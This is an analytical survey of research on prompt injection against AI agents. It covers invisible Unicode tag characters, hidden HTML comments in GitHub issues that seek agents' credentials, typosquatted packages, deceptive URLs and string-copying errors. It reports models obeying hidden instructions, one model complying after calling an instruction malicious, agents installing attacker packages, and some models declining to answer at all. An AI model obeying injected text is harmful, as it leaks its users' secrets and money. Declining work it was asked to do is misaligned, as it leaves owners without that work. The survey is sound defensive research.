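Whether invisible characters reach an agent depends on the product as well as the model. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* quotes the security researcher Joseph Thacker, who was surprised that GPT-4 and Claude Opus could understand text written in tag characters. Unicode originally provided these invisible characters to mark a text's language. The same page notes that Microsoft closed this route into its Copilot assistant in 2024.

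*Invisible Unicode Tags Smuggle Instructions Past Your LLM Filter*, published by trackr.live, reports on tests from September 2025 by the security firm FireTail, in which ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude removed incoming tag characters but Gemini and Grok did not. According to BeyondMachines, FireTail reported the problem to Google that month, and Google classed it as social engineering and declined to fix it. These accounts are second-hand, and the products may have changed since. They also concern chat products, and an agent built on the same model may not have the same filter.

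Whether hidden web text reaches an agent depends largely on the format in which the agent receives the page. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two further sources for known injection phrases and confirmed 15,387 cases, 87% of which a visitor would not see. They then asked 13 models to summarise 100 affected pages, supplied in four formats.

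| Format given to the model | Followed the hidden instruction | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML source | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Khodayari and colleagues suggest that the markup shows a model which text a page conceals, while plain text removes this warning. That may be right, but some models also couldn't take in the longer formats, so they couldn't have followed instructions in them. In about half of the cases, the instruction was in a response header, which reaches the model only in the full server response. The table therefore mixes instructions that never reached the model with instructions that it ignored.

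In six of the same 5,200 runs, a model explicitly identified the instruction as malicious but complied anyway, for example by switching to German.

### Reverse CAPTCHA

*Reverse CAPTCHA*, by the independent researcher Graves (2026), is the most direct test of noticing and decoding. Graves wrote 30 trivia questions and added to each an invisible instruction to reply with a particular wrong word. Obeying is harmless, so the test measures whether a model picks up the invisible text, not whether it refuses dangerous requests.

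He used two sets of invisible characters and gave the models different amounts of help:

- no hint that the question contained anything hidden
- a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that named the code points and stated that they encoded a hidden instruction
- a system prompt with the complete decoding rules
- the complete rules again, with the hidden text now phrased as an order to ignore all previous instructions

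Five models answered each version with and without a tool for running Python code, usually three times per question. Including control questions with no hidden text, this gave 8,308 outputs. A reply counted as compliant only if it contained the hidden answer and not the visible one. The table gives the average over all versions with hidden text.

| Model | Without code tool | With code tool |
|---|---|---|
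| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

When a model had the tool and followed the invisible instructions, its reply typically contained a short program that turned the invisible characters back into letters. Writing a program also lets a model count the r's in "strawberry", and it works even if the model could not have read the characters unaided.

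However, three of the four versions behind these averages contained a hint. In the version with no hint, no model complied more than 1.1% of the time without the tool, and compliance with the tool ranged from 0% to 11%. These lower figures apply to the plumber's invoice, because someone who can only send an email has to do without the hint.

The hints supplied a key and also revealed that there was a message to find. They appeared in the system prompt, which developers train models to trust, so they could have made models more likely to notice, decode and obey the message. Graves interprets the hinted results as a measure of what models can decode, and the unhinted results as a measure of how readily they do it on their own. He points out that some attackers could supply a hint, for example by writing the description of a tool that the agent uses. But such an attacker can already put visible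 instructions where the model will read them, so making the text invisible mainly helps to hide it from people.

With the tool and hints, GPT-5.2 obeyed about 70% of the instructions written in one set of characters and almost none in the other, while Claude Opus 4 obeyed between 48% and 68% in the first set and 100% in the second. Graves suspects that differences between the tokenisers explain these results but did not inspect them. Some characters may also never have reached GPT-5.2, since the paper describes no check of whether they arrived. Either way, a developer who tests an agent with one kind of invisible text learns little about how it handles the other.

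Phrasing the hidden text as an order to ignore previous instructions appeared to lower compliance in Claude Opus 4, from 32.0% to 23.9%, and in GPT-5.2, from 11.8% to 6.1%. It appeared to raise compliance in Claude Sonnet 4, from 43.7% to 59.6%. The comparison is uneven because every such order came with the complete decoding rules, while the first figure in each pair includes questions with no hint. Sonnet's increase may reflect only the extra help. The two decreases happened despite that help, so they are better evidence that the wording itself lowered compliance in those models.

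The paper is a preprint by a single author, and some of its numbers disagree. Its section comparing the models gives rates with the tool of 47.4% for Sonnet, 30.1% for Opus and 25.0% for Haiku, far below those in the table. These are close to the averages of the table's two columns (44.1%, 28.9% and 25.0%), so Graves probably combined the results with and without the tool and mislabelled them. The grading was also rough. An automatic search for the expected word marked only 62% to 90% of the control answers as correct, and Graves attributes the lowest scores partly to wordy replies that the search misjudged. These problems don't cast doubt on the tool's large effect, but they make the exact percentages less reliable.

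### Hidden text on GitHub

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) looked for hidden instructions to agents on GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss program code. Such a search can show whether anyone hides instructions in practice, which a laboratory test can't. Anyone with a GitHub account can report a problem (an "issue") or propose a change (a "pull request"), and many projects now have agents that read these posts and act on them.

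The researchers collected all 95 million public GitHub issues and pull requests created between June and September 2026, and added about 48 million older posts and comments from an archive. They searched these for HTML comments, which are notes in a page's source that GitHub doesn't display but an agent usually receives. After a filter removed routine software markers, 4.9 million items still contained hidden text. Two language models, used one after the other, narrowed these to 13,141 that seemed to address an AI system.

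Most of those were false leads. Projects often provide a template for new posts, and GitHub copies the template's hidden notes into every post, so the poster appears to have written them. These notes accounted for 60% of the leads. The researchers reviewed the remaining 5,251 by hand and confirmed 2,281, or about 16 per million items.

| Purpose | Findings | Main authors | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
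| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | Project members and leads | An agent marks a task as taken |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | Members and contributors | A request for reviews in Japanese |
| Restricting or exposing agents | 345 | Members and contributors, often through templates | A note telling agents not to edit a section meant for people |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 | Mostly outsiders | A fake notice asking for the agent's credentials |

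Of the hidden text aimed at agents, 98% was not an attack. The rate of findings more than doubled between June and September, but projects coordinating their own agents caused most of that growth, and attacks showed no clear trend. Attacks are harder to detect because most hidden text has another purpose. Of 1,019 items that the second language model labelled as attacks, the researchers confirmed only 32, and they found another 11 that it had put in a different category.

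There were only 43 attacks, but few were careless. Nineteen were attempts to steal secrets such as access credentials, 16 to use the agent's access for the attacker's benefit, and 8 to forge the agent's verdict on a post. More than half addressed a particular agent run by the project, and nine named that agent's tools or output fields, which the attacker must have looked up. One account posted 11 of the 43, all in its own repositories as bait for other people's agents. Of the rest, 29 came from accounts with no connection to the project. Some may be the work of security researchers, since six sent data to services that researchers favour. Thirty-four were still readable in November 2026, some of them in issues that the maintainers had closed long before.

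Nakibly and Babo also examined the README files, or introductory pages, of the two million most popular projects and decoded every stretch of invisible characters by hand. They found such characters in 1,777 files, nearly always for legitimate reasons. They found only one instruction to agents, which was to praise a named contributor's work.

They conclude that invisible Unicode plays a negligible role in practice, which goes further than their evidence. They found 43 of their 47 attacks in issues, pull requests and comments, but they searched those places only for HTML comments. A project's maintainers write its README, so the near absence of invisible instructions there is weak evidence of what outsiders put in issues. The attackers they found had little reason to use anything more elaborate, because an HTML comment hides text from people and needs no decoding. A few added a second disguise,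 apparently to get past filters. One attacker posted the same request twice, the second time with altered characters.

### Do newer agents obey?

Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks from issues and pull requests against five models from 2026. Each model acted as the targeted agent and could request tool calls, which the researchers recorded but did not run.

| Model | Obeyed | Gave no answer | Pointed out the hidden instruction |
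|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 |

Every model received the hidden text in a form that needed no decoding, so the models differed in whether they noticed the instruction or whether they obeyed it. These are hard to tell apart in Terra's results, because it never obeyed the instruction and mentioned it only three times. In the other 40 runs, it may have recognised the instruction and silently ignored it, or carried on with its task without noticing it. When the researchers removed the HTML comments, no model performed the attackers' actions.

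Luna is the smallest and fastest of the five, so a project might choose it for an agent that reads every new issue. It followed four of the eight attempts to forge a verdict and four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. When the Claude models stayed safe by giving no answer, they also failed to do the work their owner wanted. Opus 5.5 still gave no answer in six runs after the researchers had removed the hidden text.

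A score of zero out of 43 also offers limited reassurance, because a model that obeyed 7% of such attacks would still have about a 4% chance of obeying none of the 43. Each model had one attempt per attack and gave a single response, so the test didn't cover attacks that unfold over several steps or attackers who revise their text after a failure.

Prompt injection can succeed much more often when the attacker is able to retry. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports results from a general benchmark. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, while an attacker allowed up to 15 attempts succeeded in 20.0% of cases. With the same limit of 15, the attacker succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Claude Opus 5 and 43.9% against Luna.

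People attacking agents directly have had similar success. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack succeeded only if it made the agent take a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, also kept any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. The participants could read the preceding conversation and knew which action to aim for, so a stranger sending one email should expect a lower success rate.

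Neither set of results isolates disguised text, but *Poisoned Skills* (2026) compares disguised with undisguised attacks. The average success rate was 44.8% for undisguised attacks, 43.4% with invisible characters and 30.1% with phonetic spelling. Disguise doesn't seem to make the model more likely to follow the instructions, so an attacker's main reason to use it is to get past a filter or a human reviewer. None of these tests repeats Graves's unhinted condition, so they don't show whether newer agents with code tools would decode invisible text more or less often than the 0% to 11% he measured.

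## When does an agent misread or miscopy a name, address or identifier?

An agent that ignores every hidden instruction in the plumber's email can still send the money to the wrong place. It has to judge whether the payment link belongs to the plumber's company and copy the account number exactly. It can go wrong in four ways, and a model's limited access to letters could explain only two of them.

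| Error | Example | Could hidden letters be the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooking a difference | The link has one letter more than the company's real address, and the agent doesn't notice | Yes |
| Misplaced trust | The agent notices the odd address and pays anyway | No |
| Miscopying | The agent has the right account number but writes one digit wrong | Yes |
| Invention | The email contains no link, and the agent makes up a plausible one | No |

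An agent can make the same wrong payment because it overlooked a difference in a name or because it trusted a suspicious name, so the payment alone doesn't show which error occurred. An experiment has to keep the name the same and change something else to distinguish the two errors.

### Forty misspelled package names

Programmers build software from packages, ready-made pieces of code that a package manager downloads by name. Installing a package can run its code immediately, so a wrong name can give whoever registered it control of the computer. Attackers exploit this by registering names that resemble those of popular packages.

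Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, tested whether coding agents install such packages. They gave the agents small Python projects whose files contained a wrong package name, and asked them to install everything the project needed, without mentioning security. They tested nine configurations, each combining a model with a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs its commands. The main test used 40 package names in four groups of ten. Each configuration ran three times with each name, for a total of 270 runs per group. An agent failed if it ran an install command with the wrong name, whatever it did afterwards.

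| How the name was altered | Example | Failures in 270 runs | Names installed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude misspelling in the instructions | nmupy for numpy | 2 | 1 of 10 |
| Misspelling in the project's list of packages | aiohtpt for aiohttp | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| Separator added or removed | azurecore for azure-core | 53 | 10 of 10 |
| Misspelling with an innocent explanation | logruu for loguru | 36 | 9 of 10 |

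(One of the ten names in the separator group, jsonschmea for jsonschema, really has two letters swapped. It accounts for two of the 53 failures.)

Three configurations accounted for 46 of the 53 failures with separator variants and all 36 failures with an explanation. They were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, and Cursor, a code editor that chose the model automatically. Cursor installed the wrong name in 28 of its 30 runs with separator variants. Neither Claude Opus 4.8 nor GPT-5.4-mini, the cheapest of the three OpenAI models, installed any of the 40 wrong names.

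A swapped letter usually makes the tokeniser cut a word into unusual pieces, which changes the model's input a great deal. This may explain how models that don't receive letters got near-perfect results for crude misspellings. Removing a hyphen can leave "azure" and "core" almost as they were, which could be one reason separator variants got through, although Bagmar and Saraf did not examine the tokens. Another possible reason is that azurecore and azure-core are both reasonable names and only someone who knows the package can tell which is right, so even a person who sees every letter could make the same mistake.

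### Did the agents notice?

Bagmar and Saraf list ordinary misspellings, such as fastpai for fastapi and richt for rich, in the group with innocent explanations, although they describe that group's names as similar to the separator variants. Agents installed misspelled names in 2 of 270 runs without an explanation and in 36 with one. An explanation doesn't make the letters harder to read, so the increase probably came from misplaced trust. But the two groups used different packages, and some in the group with explanations are less well known, so the explanations may not account for the whole increase.

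The harness also mattered. Across the last two groups, with the same misspelled names, Sonnet 4.6 avoided the wrong name in 37 of 60 runs in Claude Code and 55 of 60 in GitHub's harness, Copilot CLI. According to Bagmar and Saraf, Sonnet ran the install command from the project's instructions in Claude Code, but in Copilot CLI it first rewrote the list of packages.

Rewriting the list may have helped without the model detecting the wrong name. The study counts a run as a success if the agent uses the correct name, even if it never mentions the wrong one. A model that reads "azurecore" and writes "azure-core" may only have produced the more familiar spelling. That tendency can corrupt copied strings, but here it may have prevented an attack.

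In 68 of the 91 failures, the agent corrected or flagged the name after running the command. The installation had failed because nobody had registered the wrong name, and that could have alerted the agent. In a smaller test with the programming language Rust, Bagmar and Saraf found that two models corrected a misspelled name only because the installation failed. The 68 cases therefore don't show how many agents would have noticed the misspelling without a failed installation.

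Other parts of the study involved no misspelling. In one, the instructions told the agent to use an additional package server, which ran on the same computer and supplied a malicious package. Opus 4.8 in Claude Code caught this in all ten runs, while the other eight configurations each caught it in at most three. In a related test, Haiku often quoted the malicious server's address correctly but trusted it as part of the company's own systems.

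By contrast, all nine configurations refused in every run to install a package that an error message recommended. The agents could read the recommendation as easily as the project's instructions, but were less likely to follow it. They also did better when someone asked them to check. Sonnet installed the malicious package from the additional server in all ten runs, but when the user then asked for a quick security review, it identified the problem every time.

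These results make misplaced trust the better explanation for most of the failures in the study, but they don't settle the matter for separator variants. Bagmar and Saraf don't report asking the same models whether azurecore and azure-core are the same string, which would have tested perception directly.

The good results for crude misspellings may also be specific to Python. When the researchers gave three models the misspelling "requets" for the JavaScript package "request", Opus rejected it, but Sonnet and GPT-5.5 installed it without comment. People make such mistakes too. More than 960 lists of required packages on GitHub include "tdqm", a misspelling of "tqdm". The study had no human comparison group, so it can't show whether agents are more or less careful than programmers.

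### Claims inside web addresses

A web address has a part that identifies its owner and other parts that the owner can choose freely. In "help.example.com/official", the owner registered "example.com" and can put anything before it, such as "help", and anything after it, such as "official". A familiar company name in one of the free parts therefore doesn't show that the company owns the site.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models cope with this in *MalURLBench*. They took known malicious websites and added reassuring text to the free parts of their addresses, leaving the registered part unchanged. The benchmark has 61,845 addresses in ten everyday situations, such as tracking a parcel or ordering food. Twelve models were given a general warning about possible attacks and had to decide whether to accept each link. The acceptance rate ranged from 32.9% for GPT-3.5-turbo to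 99.9% for Mixtral-8x7B.

These rates exaggerate the danger. When a model rejected nearly all the addresses in a situation, the researchers revised the added text until the model accepted more of them, which raised GPT-3.5-turbo's average from 14.1% to 32.9%. The message containing the link also presented it as trustworthy, for example by calling it the official tracking page. The benchmark contains only malicious addresses, so Mixtral's result may mean that it accepts any link. Most of the models are also several generations old.

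The errors don't seem to have come from misread characters. Kong and colleagues found that models accepted 71.5% of addresses containing persuasive phrases, such as a claim to be a popular delivery service, and 60.9% of addresses imitating a well-known domain. A model doesn't need to spot a changed letter to reject either type. It needs to recognise that the site's owner wrote the persuasive phrases, and to know which part of an imitation address identifies the owner.

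Acceptance also varied by scenario. Models accepted 82.9% of links in the weather scenario but fewer for parcels and food delivery, perhaps because those involve money and personal details. GPT-4o accepted 34.5% of the original addresses and GPT-4o mini accepted 90.5%, although they use the same tokeniser and so received the same tokens. The smaller model may know less about spelling.

In *ClaimMirage*, Chiba, Nakano and Koide (2026) used a better-controlled design, asking five open models whether a domain name should trigger a security alert. Each name combined a misspelled brand, the words "developer-test" and an added term. Five of the terms denied a danger, such as "not-phishing" (phishing means tricking people into revealing passwords or other information), and five others claimed approval, such as "official". Each of these terms had a control with the same number of letters and hyphens,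 such as "not-archived" for "not-phishing" and "optional" for "official". The study collected 622,080 judgements across 64 brands and 18 versions of the prompt.

The table shows how many percentage points the claims changed the alert rate by, compared with the controls. It covers one wording of the task, with the added term in the registered part of the name. In half the columns, the prompt named the imitated brand and gave its official domain for comparison.

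| Model | Denial, official domain given | Denial, no brand or domain given | Approval, official domain given | Approval, no brand or domain given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −45.3 | −8.6 | +1.1 | +65.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −32.7 | −57.8 | −0.3 | +5.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −23.8 | −64.2 | +3.3 | +18.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0 | −32.7 | 0.0 | +7.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −2.2 | +1.4 | +0.5 | +17.0 |

Llama's results are the most informative about perception. When the prompt gave the official domain, Llama raised an alert for every misspelled name without an added term and for none of the official domains, so it could tell them apart. It still raised an alert for 90.2% of the misspelled names with a control term added, but for only 44.8% of those with a denial added. The brand name was misspelled the same way in all of these cases, so evidently Llama could still read the misspelling but gave it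 less weight when the name also contained a denial.

The meaning of the added words only partly explains their effect. When the prompt gave no brand or domain, Llama's alert rate for "not-phishing" was 73.4 points lower than for the neutral "daily-record" but 2.3 points higher than for "not-archived". Most of the apparent effect therefore came from something "not-phishing" and "not-archived" share, perhaps just the word "not". Similar denials also had very different effects. When the prompt gave the official domain, "not-impersonating" lowered Llama's alert rate by 92.2 points and "not-phishing" lowered it by 16.4.

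Chiba and colleagues point out that their comparisons don't separate meaning from tokenisation, since terms of equal length can have different tokens. They also split each address into labelled parts, which should help if models have trouble reading a long name. This reduced the effect of denials from 45.3 to 19.8 points for Llama but increased it from 23.8 to 51.9 points for Gemma 3 12B.

The study doesn't show how often such claims would deceive a deployed agent, because the researchers invented the names and all five models are open and smaller than the strongest commercial ones. None of the three studies used lookalike letters from another alphabet, so they don't show whether an agent would notice the Cyrillic letter in the plumber's payment link.

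### How errors add up in a copied string

An agent that has correctly identified the account number must still write it out. If q is the chance of copying one character correctly and the string has N characters, the chance of a perfect copy is

P(perfect copy) = q^N

This is because every character has to be right, and the chances of independent events multiply. With q = 0.999, a model gets one character in a thousand wrong on average, so it copies a 64-character hash (a digital fingerprint that software uses to check files) correctly 0.999^64 = 93.8% of the time. The table gives the chance of a perfect copy for other values.

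| Chance per character | 8 characters | 22 characters | 64 characters | Ten strings of 64 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 92.3% | 80.2% | 52.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.999 | 99.2% | 97.8% | 93.8% | 52.7% |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 93.8% |

An agent that copies a thousand hashes a day would get about six of them wrong, even at the rate in the last row. To get 99.9% of hashes right, it could make only about one mistake in 64,000 characters.

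The formula assumes that errors in different characters are independent. This is doubtful, because a model writes tokens, and one wrong token can change several characters at once. A mistake also becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next token. If errors cluster, the same average error rate leaves more strings with no errors and a few with many. The formula also assumes that q is the same for every string, although some strings are harder to copy than others.

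### Copying long lists of numbers

In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked 11 open models to write a short program containing every number in a list. The lists had 100, 300 or 500 numbers, such as 56745205.12641613782888039275. A number counted as copied only if the exact string appeared in the output. Each model had about 200 attempts at each list length, across two versions of the prompt.

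Results on lists of 100 numbers varied widely between models. gpt-oss-120b copied the full list in every run, roughly 580,000 characters in total without a mistake. Mistral Large never produced a complete list and on average included 36% of the numbers.

We can also check the independence assumption against these results. If each number had the same independent chance of being right, a model that copied 97.38% of all numbers correctly would produce a perfect list of 100 about 7% of the time (0.9738^100 ≈ 0.07). The table compares this prediction with the observed results.

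| Model | Numbers copied correctly | Perfect lists predicted | Perfect lists observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.85% | 86% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99.69% | 73% | 94.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.67% | 72% | 66.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 97.38% | 7% | 94.5% |

The prediction is fairly close for Llama 3.3 70B, so its errors were probably spread over many lists. DeepSeek-R1 usually copied the whole list perfectly but left out much of it in the other runs. For a model like this, the average error rate is a poor guide to the chance that a particular string is correct.

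No model copied a complete list of 300 or 500 numbers in any of the 4,400 attempts. Haque and colleagues conclude that models become less accurate per number as the list grows, but a limit on output length could explain much of this pattern. The best runs contained 269 numbers from a list of 300 and 271 from a list of 500. The median runs of gpt-oss-120b contained 219 and 205. If accuracy per number were the main problem, a longer list should still give a higher total. The researchers suspect such a limit but had no record of output lengths to confirm it.

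The output contained none of the numbers in another 45% of attempts with 300 numbers and 57% with 500. A program that stops halfway or contains the wrong data can still run without an error message, so the user may not notice that anything is missing. These failures are serious, but they differ from the single wrong character that the formula describes, and they are easier to catch because counting the entries would reveal most of them.

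### Random strings and long runs of one letter

*Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) found that strong models copy random letters almost perfectly but have trouble with repetition. The study asked Qwen3.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, the last two at two levels of reasoning each, to copy strings of 30 to 3,000 lowercase letters. Some strings were random, some consisted of long blocks of the same letter, and some repeated a single letter throughout.

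With the repetitive strings, models sometimes wrote far too many letters or stopped early. Qwen3.5 returned nothing for 69 of the 250 strings of a single repeated letter and 43 of the 250 strings with blocks, but it always returned an answer for random strings.

The difference comes from how models keep their place, not from how familiar the text is. When a model copies a random string, it can find the last few tokens it wrote in the original and then copy the token that follows. This doesn't work in a run of 300 b's, where every place looks the same. GPT-4o's tokeniser turns such a run into 75 identical tokens of four b's, so the model has to know how many it has written.

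Guo and colleagues also trained small models from scratch to copy strings of up to 2,000 letters, comparing five common ways of handling token order. Near the maximum length, the model that did best on strings of one repeated letter copied 25.7% of them correctly, but it copied 97.2% of random strings correctly.

A modified model did much better because it received each position's distance from the start of the string, represented by the remainders after division by 5, 7, 11 and 13. Position 300 gives the remainders 0, 6, 3 and 1, while position 301 gives 1, 0, 4 and 2. No combination repeats until 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005, so each position up to that point has its own label. The modified model copied all three kinds of string perfectly up to 2,000 letters and almost perfectly up to 5,000. At 5,008 letters, its accuracy on random strings fell to 0.35%, which is good evidence that it relied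 on these labels.

The result with random strings is more relevant to most identifiers. If a model copies 90% of random 3,000-letter strings perfectly, and the errors are independent, it would copy a 64-character hash correctly 99.8% of the time. An identifier with a long row of zeros might be riskier, but the shortest string tested had 30 letters, which is longer than the runs in most identifiers.

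In this test, the models only had to copy a string that came immediately before the answer. The scoring ignored extra spaces and quotation marks, which can matter in an identifier. An agent may read an account number at the start of a long job and need it again after opening several other documents, some with similar numbers. It could then choose the wrong number and copy it without error. Neither copying study covers this situation.

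### Broken file paths

A problem with exact strings can distort an experiment on something else, as happened in *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026). The study tested whether presenting error messages differently helps agents recover from failed tool calls. In one part, a coding agent used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B to fetch data, write it to a file and run tests.

In the main run, folder names broke the agent's file paths. Even in tasks where no tool failed, the new way of presenting errors appeared to lower the share of successful runs by 67 percentage points. The researchers then repeated the 72 affected runs with folder names in ASCII, the basic character set for unaccented English letters, digits and common punctuation. The apparent drop disappeared, although one tool call still broke off.

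Characters outside ASCII may need several tokens each, which gives a model more chances to write them incorrectly. But the comparison between the two sets of runs doesn't show that the models were at fault, because the software that ran them also had defects, one of which could interrupt a tool call. A developer who tests an agent only with English folder names would miss either problem.

A wrong path often produces an immediate error because no such file exists, but a payment to a wrong account number can go through without warning.

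### Invented package names

Models sometimes write the name of a package that does not exist, and an attacker who predicts the name can register it and wait for an agent to install it. Earlier research catalogued 205,000 such names, according to Bagmar and Saraf. In their own test from June 2026, they gave seven models a project that used the package Celery but did not name it in the instructions, and every model worked out the correct name from the code in every run. This was an easy case, because Celery is popular and has the same name in the code as in the package manager. The test is therefore weak evidence about obscure packages, where a model is more likely to have to guess. Better access to letters would not prevent invented names, because there is no original name for the model to misread.

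## Can "the model cannot read that" serve as a safeguard?

An agent cannot obey a disguised instruction that it cannot decode. If the plumber's email contains a request for bank statements, written in invisible characters that the agent's model can't turn back into words, the request has no effect, however persuasive it is and however readily the model follows orders. A developer might conclude that such text needs no further attention.

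The argument is attractive because many defences against prompt injection depend on the model recognising an instruction as hostile and declining it, and a clever attacker can manipulate that judgement. But persuasion can't make a model read text it is unable to read. In the formula that multiplies the probabilities of the four stages from arrival to obedience, a decoding probability of zero makes the product zero.

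The logic is sound, but the premise that the model cannot decode the text has to hold for all the text that arrives while the agent is in use. Developers usually know only that the model did not decode the text in their tests. Even if the premise is true, it covers only one agent. That agent can forward an email it can't read, or save it to a shared folder, and the next agent to open it may have a better model or more tools.

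### Five conditions

A developer can rely on such a limit only if

- it holds for text that an attacker chooses, as well as for typical text
- it holds for the next version of the model
- it holds when the agent's tools are on
- it holds over many attempts
- someone notices when it stops holding.

Attackers look for the disguise that the model reads best, so a low average accuracy across many disguises is a poor measure of the risk.

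A safeguard that relies on a model's poor spelling may fail in the next version, because model providers treat poor spelling as a defect and work to remove it. Converting a model to read bytes would remove much of it at once. A provider that succeeds will announce an improvement and has no reason to warn customers that they have lost a safeguard.

Tools can have the same effect overnight, as the code tool did in *Reverse CAPTCHA*.

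The last condition is the easiest to overlook. A program that removes suspicious text can keep a record of what it removed, but a model that fails to read the text usually leaves no trace. The logs look the same until the model succeeds in reading it, so the first sign of trouble may be that the bank statements are gone.

### One success in a hundred

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

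P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 500 messages independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%. On average, five would succeed.

| Success rate per message | 50 messages | 500 messages | 5,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39.5% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.3% |

A compliance rate of 1% is realistic. Without hints or a code tool, the models in Graves's test complied with at most 1.1% of the invisible instructions. With the tool but no hints, the highest rate was 11%, and at that rate 40 messages give a 99% chance of at least one success.

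To keep the chance of any success in 500 messages below 1%, the success rate per message would have to be below about 1 in 50,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take roughly 150,000 tests without a single success. Few developers run nearly that many for one kind of disguise.

Real attempts are not fully independent. In the benchmark results that Schneier on Security reported, a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of fifteen would succeed in 37.6% of cases, but the observed figure was 20.0%. Some cases are probably hard however often the attacker tries, so assuming independence can overstate the risk.

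This is only partly reassuring. Suppose the 1% average comes from one disguise in a hundred that always works and others that never do. Resending a failed message 500 times would then achieve nothing, but an attacker who varies the disguise would eventually find the one that works and could use it every time.

### Leaving disguised text unfiltered

A developer who relies on the model's character-level limits to protect an agent avoids building a filter, which could damage text that uses invisible characters legitimately.

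The attacker chooses how to disguise the text, and a model that fails to decode one disguise may decode another, as GPT-5.2 did with Graves's two sets of invisible characters. The attacker can also hide text in a way that requires no decoding. Most of the attackers that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub hid plain English in a part of the page that people don't see. Even disguising the text itself can provide the model with little protection. In *Poisoned Skills*, phonetic spelling lowered the attack success rate far more than invisible characters did, but attacks still succeeded at two thirds of the original rate.

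So an agent that reads email from strangers already fails the first condition. The other two uses of the limit suit the defender better, because the defender writes the text.

### Puzzles to tell people from bots

Websites keep out automated visitors with CAPTCHAs, short tests that people should pass and programs should fail. Distorted letters no longer work well for this, so researchers have looked for other tasks that models find hard. In *Bot or Human?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) proposed FLAIR, a method meant to expose a chatbot with a single question. Many of its questions involve characters. One asks how often a letter occurs in a string of 30, and another asks for the spelling of "peach" after replacing each letter according to a rule (the answer is "mango").

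Ten people answered ten questions of each kind, with ten seconds for most questions. Several models answered the same kinds of question. The researchers also told GPT-4 either to reason step by step or to write a Python program, which they then ran.

| Task | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4, step by step | GPT-4, writing a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter | 100% | 21% | 33% | 100% |
| Respell a word by a rule | 100% | 8% | 56% | 100% |
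| Make random edits to a string | 100% | 6% | 13% | 100% |
| Count the islands on a small map | 100% | 7% | 10% | 100% |
| Pick out a picture drawn in characters | 100% | 6% | 2% | 0% |

Four of these five tasks therefore failed the tools condition in the study that introduced them. In 2023, someone still had to tell GPT-4 to write a program. Wang and colleagues warned that later models might recognise such tasks by themselves, which would undermine the method.

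In *Are You Human?*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and Mirsky (2024) made the test more realistic by telling models to pose as a car salesman or an aggressive tax official. The researchers then interrupted the conversation with short tasks, such as counting letters or comparing 9.11 with 9.9. These tasks exposed the nine models 78.4% of the time.

Inability to solve the tasks explains only part of that figure. The models often ignored the question and kept playing their role, and the required format left them little room to work out an answer. They did better when their only instruction was to solve such tasks, with the best model averaging 56%, compared with 78% for people. If half of all respondents were people and half were bots using that model, a third of those who failed a question would be people.

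Gressel and colleagues also tested prompts designed to make a model drop its role, some of them in rare languages or base64 encoding. They asked 41 people to respond to these and found that 20 were secretly using language models. Those participants gave themselves away by replying fluently in Hmong, Zulu or base64, which models do well and few people can do.

Newer models still make some character-level mistakes, as ChatGPT did with "cranberry", but a website can't rely on these mistakes as a safeguard when a code tool prevents them.

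Text drawn as ASCII art, a large pattern of ordinary characters, has remained hard for models to read for longer. In *Perceptual Gaps*, Chong (2026) generated strings of 7 to 15 letters and digits and drew them this way. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read none of the strings correctly when given the art as text. When given it as an image, the best of them, Gemini 3 Flash, read 0.16% correctly.

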